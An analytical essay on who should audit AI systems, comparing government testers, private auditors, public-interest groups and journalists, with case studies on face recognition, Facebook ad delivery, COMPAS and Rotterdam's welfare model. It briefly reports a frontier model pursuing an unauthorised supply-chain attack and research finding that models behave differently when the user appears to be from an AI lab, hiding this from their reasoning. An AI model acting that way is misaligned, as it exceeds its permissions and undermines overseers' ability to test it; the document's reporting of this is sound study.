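These figures allow a rough check on the earlier assumption that a frontier audit takes 1,200 staff-days. Thirty models in about two years is 15 a year. A hundred people working 200 days a year would supply 20,000 staff-days, or about 1,330 per model. The real figure is probably lower, because the institute started with fewer people and its staff spend part of their time on research, but this estimate suggests that the assumption is not wildly wrong.

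Much of this record comes from the institute's own account, and the vulnerabilities it found don't show how many it missed. Its expertise is also concentrated in cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, so its success is weak evidence that a government could assemble a team to audit hiring tools.

The institute's expertise gives it no authority over companies, which share their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Accounts differ on how much the institute normally sees. It claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

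Skilled testers can also have accidents. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software or suppliers that others rely on).

### How government tested face recognition

An expert can still fail to ask an important question. NIST, the US standards institute, began testing commercial face recognition products in 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen, so they can't tune it to the test. NIST then counts false matches, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

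For years the headline results were error rates across a whole collection of photographs, which can hide a much higher error rate for one group. If 90% of the photographs show white people and the rest show Black people, a product that makes errors on 1% of white faces and 10% of Black faces has an overall error rate of only 1.9%.

NIST had done some work on the subject. One of its scientists, Jonathon Phillips, co-wrote a 2011 paper which found that algorithms developed in East Asia were better at recognising East Asian faces, while Western algorithms were better at recognising white faces. A 2015 NIST test of gender-classification software found more errors on women. But NIST had not systematically compared error rates by race across the products in its vendor tests.

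In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Existing photo collections contained too few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by gender and skin type and ran it through the companies' public services.

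All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 21–35%, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%, did not reveal this gap. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up test by Raji and Buolamwini, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months and had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

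NIST published a study of demographic differences in December 2019, 22 months after *Gender Shades*. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. No outside group could have obtained most of these photographs, which came from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots.

This let NIST measure errors in software that identifies people, the kind police use to find suspects. *Gender Shades* could not do so because it tested software that guesses a person's gender. When the software NIST tested compared two photographs, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. On the mugshots, Native Americans had the highest rate of false matches. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and a few of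 the most accurate products for searching large databases had no detectable gap in false matches. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the differences, perhaps by training on more varied photographs.

The case for public testing is that NIST had government photographs, the cooperation of 99 companies, and enough staff and computing power to cover much of the industry. Outsiders had covered only three products. NIST also published results for named products, so buyers could compare them.

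The main argument against government auditing here is that NIST took a long time to look for accuracy gaps between demographic groups, despite having the means. One plausible reason is that border and law enforcement agencies helped fund the tests and mostly wanted to know which products were the most accurate overall. Participation was also voluntary, and Amazon had not submitted its product to NIST by 2019. Raji and Buolamwini, who didn't need permission, tested the product's gender classification and found a 31% error rate on darker-skinned women.

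### Regulatory timescales and model releases

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and launched the next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about two months later, on 9 June. This is only one example, and the four releases a year assumed earlier would average one every three months. Most government procedures take longer than three months.

| Process | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
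| Making a law | EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to the first duties for makers of general-purpose models (August 2025) | 52 months |
| Starting to enforce a law | New York City's bias audits for hiring tools, from the council's vote to enforcement | 20 months |
| Buying outside help | Usual minimum notice and bidding period for a large US federal contract | 45 days |
| Investigating a company | Rite Aid, from its last use of face recognition to its settlement with the FTC | 41 months |
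| Testing a model | UK AI Security Institute, from the announcement of Mythos to published findings | 6 days |

A slow procedure does less harm when the rule it produces is general. A rule that developers must test each model before release can stay in force for years, so legislators don't need to pass a new law for every model, but a rule that specifies which tests to use may soon be out of date. The EU was still debating its AI Act when chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through.

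Delay is more damaging in an investigation. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, particularly in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff had followed or searched some of them. By the time the case was settled in December 2023, the company had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. The settlement banned it from using face recognition for five years, which may deter other companies but came too late to protect those customers.

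Testing has to be finished before the next release, and government testers have a good record of doing this. The UK institute probably took longer than six days to test Mythos, since it may have started before the announcement, but it published results while they were still useful. It also lost early access for 17 days, which would have used up more than a quarter of a two-month interval between releases. Political interference caused that delay, so more staff wouldn't have prevented it.

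Private auditors would do little to speed up the slower procedures, because they can't make laws or impose fines. Relying on them also adds a task, since the government must first write rules on who may audit.

### The shortage of private auditors

Private auditing also faces a shortage of experts. Respondents to a 2023 consultation by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned that there was no adequate workforce for evaluating AI, according to the agency's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). Anthropic told NTIA that most people skilled in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) worked inside AI companies. Faveri, Auld and Renckens warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024) that competition for scarce auditors could make audits slower and more expensive.

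METR had 35 staff in August 2026, and its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the funds it needs but that the supply of skilled people limits its growth. METR is one of the best-known outside testers of frontier models, yet it stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs.

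Legislators are increasing demand for audits. In September 2026, California passed laws on verification organisations and a registry of evaluators, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). A Massachusetts bill would go further and, according to Irwin, require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months.

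With five developers, that would mean 15 risk evaluations a year. If each took the 960 staff-days of testing assumed earlier, they would require 72 full-time testers, about twice METR's staff. METR has also agreed to place six people inside Anthropic. Doing the same at all five developers would take 30 of its 35 staff. Even with enough staff, a company that releases a model every two months could launch and replace one between evaluations.

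The UK institute has about three times as many people as METR, although its usual maximum salary is less than half of METR's. The comparison is imperfect because salaries are generally lower in London than in the San Francisco Bay Area and METR has had less money for most of its existence. But it suggests that experts will work for government auditors too.

Public and private auditors of frontier models also recruit from largely the same small group of people. If METR hires a tester from the UK institute, the total number of testers doesn't change. Private auditing adds capacity only if it attracts people who would otherwise stay at an AI company, perhaps because they would refuse a government salary or couldn't get a security clearance.

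The shortage is probably less severe for hiring tools. Many statisticians and employment lawyers already know how to analyse discrimination, and consulting firms could train them to examine software. Faveri and colleagues suggest that auditing firms retrain their existing staff, but say this depends on clearer standards for what an AI audit involves.

More staff wouldn't necessarily give frontier auditors better tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that frontier models behave differently on the same tasks depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, which alerted testers. Newer ones don't, and Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field doesn't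 know how to solve the problem. Government testers face it too, and the UK institute is studying whether models can detect when they are being tested.

Raji and colleagues expected outside auditors to fill in for government, but some legislators now expect the reverse. Before releasing the outline of the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Jacobs told Irwin that the bill would provide for a transition to verification organisations and "in the meantime, have the government do some of that".

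### Nine audit regimes compared

Stein and colleagues studied nine audit regimes to find conditions that favour public or private auditors. Eight were in the United States and covered civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's supervision of large online platforms. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, then recorded who did each part.

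Next they rated the conditions in each industry as low, medium or high, using a public statistic or document for each. They judged the potential harm to outsiders from the UK's official register of national risks, and uncertainty about the risks from the length of technical standards and how many were still in draft. They used salaries to judge how rare the necessary skills were. They also rated how concentrated the market was, how sensitive the information was, how invasive a test had to be and how much press attention the industry received.

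Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where potential harm was serious, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checks were expensive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials collect and judge evidence themselves. Private laboratories test the huge variety of radio devices, and the government mainly supervises the laboratories.

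Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies, or specialists they appoint, should run the AI tests that concern critical risks or require access to a model's internal workings. A private market under public supervision could handle standardised tests that need only a model's outputs, along with audits of a company's management and most security audits.

This division seems sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions. Aviation ranked second for public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people.

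Some of the ratings are also doubtful. Accounting scored low for harm to outsiders because the British risk register doesn't list an accounting disaster, although Enron's collapse cost many employees their pensions. AI's average score could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86 out of 3, depending on the assumptions. Securities ratings scored 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI might belong near either end of the range. The recommendation for heavy public involvement therefore depends on accepting that AI's risks are severe and uncertain.

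They based their estimate that a large country would need hundreds of public auditors partly on scaled-up staff numbers from other industries. They checked it by asking 11 people with experience of AI auditing how many staff each type of test would need. Three worked at AI companies, three at regulators, three at non-profits and two at universities. If the risks proved serious, the estimate within one to three years was 10 to 100 people for a month for four types of test, including expert red-teaming and studies of how people interact with a model.

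Together, those four tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. To test 20 models a year, a government would need 67 to 667 full-time testers. That range is consistent with "hundreds", but it is too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

The estimates based on other industries have held up poorly because they rise with the AI industry's revenue, which has grown enormously since 2024. Even if revenue had only quadrupled, the method would now give 400 to 800 staff based on medical devices and 5,000 to 8,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The estimate based on what the tests involve has held up better. The UK institute has tested about 15 models a year with around 100 technical staff, which is towards the lower end of that estimate's range.

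Stein and colleagues proposed that public bodies or their appointees do the tests that require the deepest access, but companies have not followed this division of work. In 2026, six staff members of METR, which no government had appointed, got access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. The same year, the UK's public testers temporarily lost even their early access to new models. Without a law that gives public testers a right of access, companies can largely decide whose expertise gets used.

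## How public-interest groups audit AI systems

Companies rarely let public-interest groups see inside their AI systems, so these groups mostly test the systems from the outside, as any user or customer could. Civil rights organisations, digital rights campaigns and non-profit research labs do this work, often with academics. Companies can easily dismiss findings based on weak methods, so the case for recognising these groups as auditors depends a good deal on how well outside testing works.

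### Four ways to test from outside

A group that wants to test a chatbot or a search engine can script its queries. It might send a chatbot 50 questions about how to vote, in several languages, and count the wrong answers. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can change the answer, so the tester has to repeat and rephrase each question. The company may also update the model halfway through the test. Choosing inputs that resemble real use is even harder. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, and one warned that however much testers vary the inputs, they can still end up with combinations that no real user would have.

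An auditor can create matched test accounts that differ in only one trait, such as gender, make them behave identically and compare what the platform shows them. Campaigners against housing discrimination have long used a similar method, sending a Black tester and a white tester to ask about the same flat. The accounts can differ by accident, for instance if one set logs on in the morning and the other in the evening. They also have no history, so the platform may treat them differently from real users. Creating them takes a lot of work, and most platforms forbid them, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They instead buy two similar ads, aim them at the same people and compare who sees each one.

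Scraping means using a program to visit web pages and copy what is on them. The tester supplies a list of pages and gets back a dataset of, for example, prices or search rankings. The program can cover thousands of pages, but a site redesign can break it and leave gaps in the data. A platform may also show a suspected scraper different content than it shows a person.

Volunteers can also donate data, usually by installing a browser extension that records what they see. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected data this way to study YouTube's recommendations in a project called YouTube Regrets. Donated data shows what real people saw, which test accounts can't do, but volunteers are not a random sample. People who join a project with that name probably dislike their recommendations more than most users do. Such a project can show that a problem exists, but it is much less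 reliable for estimating how common the problem is.

### A matched-account test with numbers

Suppose a group suspects that a job site recommends management jobs to men more often than to women. It creates 100 male accounts and 100 female accounts, gives them all the same CV and checks whether a management job appears in the first ten recommendations. A management job appears for 30 of the male accounts and 22 of the female accounts, a difference of eight percentage points.

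That difference could be due to chance. A standard way to check, which Imana, Korolova and Heidemann also used, is to divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men and women who saw a management job, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of accounts, and p is the share for both groups combined, which is 26%. The standard error is 0.062, so z is about 1.3. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if the site treated men and women alike. This difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 20 points, so the site might slightly favour women.

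If the group used 400 accounts of each kind and found the same shares, z would be about 2.6 and the interval would run from about 2 to 14 points. The group could then reasonably conclude that the site favours men, but it still wouldn't know whether the gap was small or large.

The formula assumes that every observation is independent. Checking 100 accounts four times each gives less information than checking 400 accounts once, because the site may repeat its earlier recommendations. Testing many traits also makes a false positive more likely. If a group tests 20 traits that make no difference, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Anyone who reads only about that result will be misled, even if every calculation is correct.

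### Housing and job ads on Facebook

Outsiders have repeatedly tested Facebook's advertising for discrimination since 2016, when journalists at ProPublica found that they could stop users with certain "ethnic affinities" from seeing a housing ad. Over the next two years, civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions against the company. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three local fair-housing groups filed one of them in March 2018. Their own investigations had confirmed the discriminatory practices, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition.

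Facebook settled all five in March 2019. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) sets out the terms. Advertisers of housing, jobs or credit would have to use a separate part of the site, where they could not target people by age, gender or postcode. Facebook would meet the groups regularly and let them test whether the reforms were working. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Facebook Settlement* (2019) adds that the four fair-housing groups would get $500,000 in advertising credit and that Facebook would help pay for the Alliance's training of the housing industry. The Alliance thus agreed to monitor a company that was funding some of its work.

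The reforms mainly restricted targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. They did much less about delivery, Facebook's choice of who among those people actually sees it. Facebook had said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination. A month after the settlement, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) presented evidence that it did. Two of the six researchers worked at Upturn, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and civil rights, and the rest were academics.

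For the 2019 paper "Discrimination through Optimization", researchers from the nonprofit Upturn and two universities spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and aimed them at the same audiences. In the most extreme cases, an ad for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and one for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. Black users also made up a much larger share of the audience for some housing ads than for others.

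The researchers also found part of the cause without seeing any of Facebook's code. They ran ads with pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women, but made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently to men and women. Users couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so software was probably classifying them and predicting who would be interested.

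AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, repeated the tests with European users and got similar results. But Facebook could have argued that its system was showing jobs to the people best qualified for them, which US law may allow. To rule out this explanation, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar skills but had different proportions of male and female workers. For example, 98% of drivers at the pizza chain Domino's were men, while more than half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women.

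They ran the ads in February 2021, after Facebook's deadline for the new targeting rules. In all nine comparisons, Facebook showed the two ads to significantly different proportions of men and women, and the differences followed the existing make-up of the workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and only just. Even if LinkedIn treated the ads alike, there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result. The LinkedIn test was less precise, however, because the site doesn't report ad viewers' gender. The researchers had to infer it from users' counties, which LinkedIn withheld for 31–43% of the ad views they checked.

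In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads. Its new system adjusts bids so that the people who see an ad more closely match the eligible audience by race and gender. Meta pays the official reviewer, a consultancy called Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department approved. Guidehouse checks calculations on summary data that Meta supplies, but it runs no test ads.

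For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), all four of them academics, bought 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches on Meta's mitigation system. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the imbalance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across all 36 pairs, the labelled ads reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost about 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

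They also found loopholes in the settlement. It counts how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman can count as equal treatment. It also lets 19% of the larger housing ads miss the main target for race. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could meet the target while leaving most views unadjusted. There is no evidence that Meta does this.

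The finding that the system reduces racial imbalance is weaker than it looks. Only Meta knows the system's exact target for racial mix, so the researchers estimated it from ads the system had already adjusted. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to that estimate. The findings on reach and cost don't have this problem.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to make little difference. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% when the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when it was labelled as a housing ad. The test used a single ad shown to three audiences, so it needs repeating. Still, the official reviewer would not have found this result, because the settlement covers only housing.

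Raji and colleagues suggested that academics might neglect questions that matter to affected communities. The Facebook tests only partly support this. Journalists exposed the original problem and civil rights groups turned it into legal demands, but academics did most of the later measurement, and they chose a question that mattered a great deal to people looking for homes and jobs.

### Which auditors bring about change

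Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared six kinds of auditor in *AI auditing*. They collected 341 papers published between 2018 and 2022 to study academic auditors, then read reports, websites and news coverage about selected organisations of the other five kinds. They defined impact as a change that resulted directly from an audit, such as a redesigned product, a new policy or a fine. They also counted press coverage of a neglected harm.

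| Auditors | Examined | Impact recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 papers | Often unclear; some press coverage and changes to products |
| Civil society | Six organisations | Court victories, press coverage, suspended or abandoned systems |
| Journalists | Two news outlets | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to products |
| Regulators | Two public bodies | Fines and standards |
| Law firms | Three firms | Abandoned government algorithms, all from one non-profit firm |
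| Consultancies | Three firms | Mostly unclear; some influence on policy |

They judged that journalists had the most impact and that civil society groups often had a lot of impact too, usually through the courts. For example, the ACLU won an injunction against cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, where an algorithm had set the amounts. The Information Commissioner's Office, a UK regulator, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effect of consultants' work was hard to trace, partly because their clients often keep it private. HireVue commissioned an audit from ORCAA and later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group had complained to the FTC.

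The comparison is unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues included hundreds of ordinary papers but only two news outlets, which they chose for their prominence. Two well-known university projects might have looked just as influential. *Gender Shades*, for instance, led companies to improve their products. Birhane and colleagues also relied on documents that auditors had published about themselves, and an organisation that depends on donations has good reason to publicise its successes.

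Birhane and colleagues found that an audit was more likely to lead to change if it named a specific product and made a specific demand, and that how the auditors communicated their results also mattered. They don't conclude that the type of auditor matters most. Academics could audit in this way, but the word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the summaries of their product audits, while some form of "bias" appeared in about a third.

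### What auditors lack

Auditors have many more tools for measuring AI systems than for bringing about change. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools, including software, checklists and guides. Nearly half help set standards, and 75 of those only state principles. About 120 measure a system's performance. Around 45 help auditors identify systems that may be causing harm, and only two help them present the results to the public. These counts don't measure how useful the tools are, but the interviews suggest that the shortages are real.

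The practitioners complained most often about the difficulty of getting data. Twitter and Reddit had begun to charge for access that researchers relied on. Companies that do offer access often want to know the purpose of a study in advance, which gives them a chance to interfere. Auditors who collect their own data spend a lot of time repairing scrapers, and some fear legal action. Even auditors with good access have to figure out what the tables and columns in a dataset mean, which one government auditor estimated was 90% of the work.

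Many auditors build their own tools because nothing suitable exists, then struggle to pay to maintain them. Several of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted long-term funding and a shared collection of tools. The researchers found interviewees largely through their own contacts in North America and Europe, so auditors elsewhere may have different needs.

### The objection from advocacy, and others

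Public-interest groups usually want a particular outcome, and critics worry that this affects their results. A group might measure badly, for example by choosing questions that make a chatbot look worse than it is, or it might measure well but examine only companies it already dislikes.

Published methods and replication are a good answer to the worry that an auditor's politics shaped its findings. Ali and colleagues published the delivery figures for their ads, and other researchers then found similar patterns with different ads and in different countries. One group's politics is unlikely to have produced all of those results. A failed replication is less conclusive, because the company may have changed its system in the meantime.

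Replication does little to correct a biased choice of target. If a group tests ten platforms and reports only the worst, the public will get a misleading picture of the industry even if another team confirms the finding. A group that raises money by exposing harm also has little reason to publicise a clean result. It could reduce this problem by announcing its tests in advance and publishing everything it finds, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann did when they reported that LinkedIn had largely passed.

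Auditors can have good reasons to single out a target. Birhane and colleagues found that naming a specific product makes an audit more effective, and a fair-housing group would be neglecting its job if it ignored the country's largest advertising platform. Companies also choose what their hired auditors examine, often less openly. A biased choice of target is a serious problem only if people treat the resulting audits as a survey of the whole industry, or if nobody audits the other companies.

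Another of these groups' main contributions is that they can choose what to investigate. They often hear about a problem before anyone has measured it, because they represent the people it affects. In the Facebook cases, the Communications Workers of America and older workers together brought a complaint about age discrimination in job ads. Several auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that contact with affected people helped them anticipate harms they would otherwise have missed, although some warned against consulting people just for show.

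These groups can also be persistent. Raji and colleagues credit repeated audits with revealing that Facebook's ads still discriminated after the company had said it would stop. Thin funding makes repeated audits hard to sustain. The ads for the 2021 study cost only about $5,000, but the work took several months. Publishing the methods lets others reuse them, but someone still has to pay for the next audit. *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two non-profits that test platforms, asked the EU to ensure that non-profit auditors could get funding that didn't depend on the platforms.

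A clever outside experiment can narrow down the internal cause of a result a great deal, as the transparent pictures showed, so the objection that outside tests miss internal causes is only partly right. But outsiders couldn't see what data Facebook had used to train its software or whether its engineers had considered alternatives, and repeating the tests wouldn't have revealed either.

A more serious limitation is that outside testing works best on products anyone can use. Anybody can buy a Facebook ad or question a chatbot, but usually only employers can buy a hiring tool. A group could send employers matched applications, but it would see only who got an interview, which also depends on the recruiter. So the tools government inspectors are least likely to reach are also among the hardest for outsiders to test without permission.

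### What certification would add

Certification would do little to help a group run the tests described here. A group doesn't need a qualification to buy an ad, and the fair-housing groups got permission to test Facebook's platform by suing the company. A certificate might make courts and regulators take a group's findings more seriously, but published data and a successful replication can do that too.

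A certificate would be much more valuable if it brought legal rights. EU law on large online platforms uses the term "independent audit" only for audits by auditors whom the platforms hire and who get access to internal systems. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics wanted these auditors to consider evidence from outside researchers, including those without official approval. They also wanted approved researchers to see unredacted audit reports. For hiring tools, a certificate that let a public-interest group run the software itself would solve a problem that better outside methods can't.

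Raji and colleagues suggest that a professional body could also set rules on when auditors are protected from legal action, and withdraw the credentials of anyone who misused a company's data. That might reassure companies and help small groups that can't afford lawyers. But certified auditors might have to tell a company what they planned to test, and a company that knows which ads or accounts belong to auditors can treat them differently. Even a certified group would therefore have good reason to keep some of its tests unannounced.

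## How journalists audit AI systems

Journalists, like public-interest groups, can test an AI system from the outside, but they are also used to obtaining material that an organisation would rather keep private. They request official records, talk to employees in confidence, obtain leaked documents and interview people the system has affected. Some newsrooms also employ programmers and statisticians. Birhane and colleagues found that audits by The Markup, an American outlet that investigates technology companies, were often more thorough and easier to reproduce than some academic studies.

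### Records, sources and interviews

Public-records laws let anyone request documents from a government body, which must release them unless an exemption applies. If the body refuses, a newsroom may have the patience and the lawyers to fight the refusal. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for an investigation of welfare algorithms, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

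Documents can also lead reporters to people. For Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, reporters used records requests to get officials' internal emails and a scorecard that Dutch municipalities had used to look for welfare fraud. Their partners traced the original developers, who confirmed that another program used the same calculations. Several municipalities had kept using that program after the Netherlands phased out the scorecard in 2020, which testing the software would not have revealed.

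Employees who think a system is harmful may speak only if a reporter promises them anonymity. An auditor hired by the company is less likely to hear from them. Raji and colleagues cite a study of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance.

Records requests mostly reach public bodies, which leaves a large gap. A city that scores welfare recipients has to answer a request, but a private employer that scores job applicants usually doesn't.

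### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions. American courts have used the scores to help make decisions such as whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published a test of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

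ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The county sheriff released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, then looked up their later arrests in public court and jail records. They matched the records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor offenses such as traffic tickets. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

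ProPublica's reporters had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given 805 a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. Of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, it had given 349 such a score, or 23%. It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

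The accompanying story, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, illustrated these errors with two people. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager COMPAS rated high risk after she took a child's bicycle, had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white man it rated low risk, was serving eight years for later breaking into a warehouse. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show readers how a false positive or false negative can affect someone's life.

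Northpointe disputed the analysis. It argued that a score is fair if Black and white defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, which statisticians call calibration across groups. ProPublica's own figures gave this argument considerable support. Of those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

### Why both sides could be right

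The two findings are compatible because the groups had different base rates of reoffending. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. To see why this matters, suppose a score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
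| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. The general relationship is:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

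Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and s are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

The false positive rate would be 40% in both groups if the score wrongly flagged 280 people in group B instead of 120. But then only 180 of the 460 people flagged in group B, or 39%, would reoffend, and a judge would have to know a person's group to interpret a flag.

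Later in 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a score can't be equally well calibrated for two groups and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives, unless the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The mathematics doesn't settle which standard a court should use. Judges may want a score that means the same for everyone. Defendants who would not reoffend have more reason to care about the false positive rate, since a false positive could keep them in jail. The base rates are also open to question, because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score could look well calibrated while repeating that bias.

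An audit's result depends on the standard the auditor chooses. An auditor who checked only whether COMPAS was well calibrated could have passed it, while one who compared false positive rates would have failed it on the same data.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for factors such as age, sex, previous crimes and later reoffending. This finding is less secure because Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret and ProPublica's statistical model included only a few of the topics in the 137 questions. Answers on the other topics might account for some of the gap.

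ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the two-year dataset contained too many reoffenders, because ProPublica had misapplied its time limit to them. The base rates above are therefore too high, and so are the shares of flagged people who reoffended. The error did not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

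### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

ProPublica had no access to the internal workings of COMPAS. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED got much more access to a model that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year, it investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest-ranked. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

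In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe nearly two years of requests and negotiations. Rotterdam first released the code it had used to train the model, along with a list of the 315 inputs and the city's own evaluations. It later handed over the model itself, when it faced possible court action. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and instead sent charts summarising the data. The reporters found the individual records in the code behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes.

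Rotterdam had not meant to release the records and asked the reporters to delete them. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the reporters decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication. They were lucky to get this access. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

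With the model and the records, the team could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters combined several traits, the profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as the profile of a single Dutch man.

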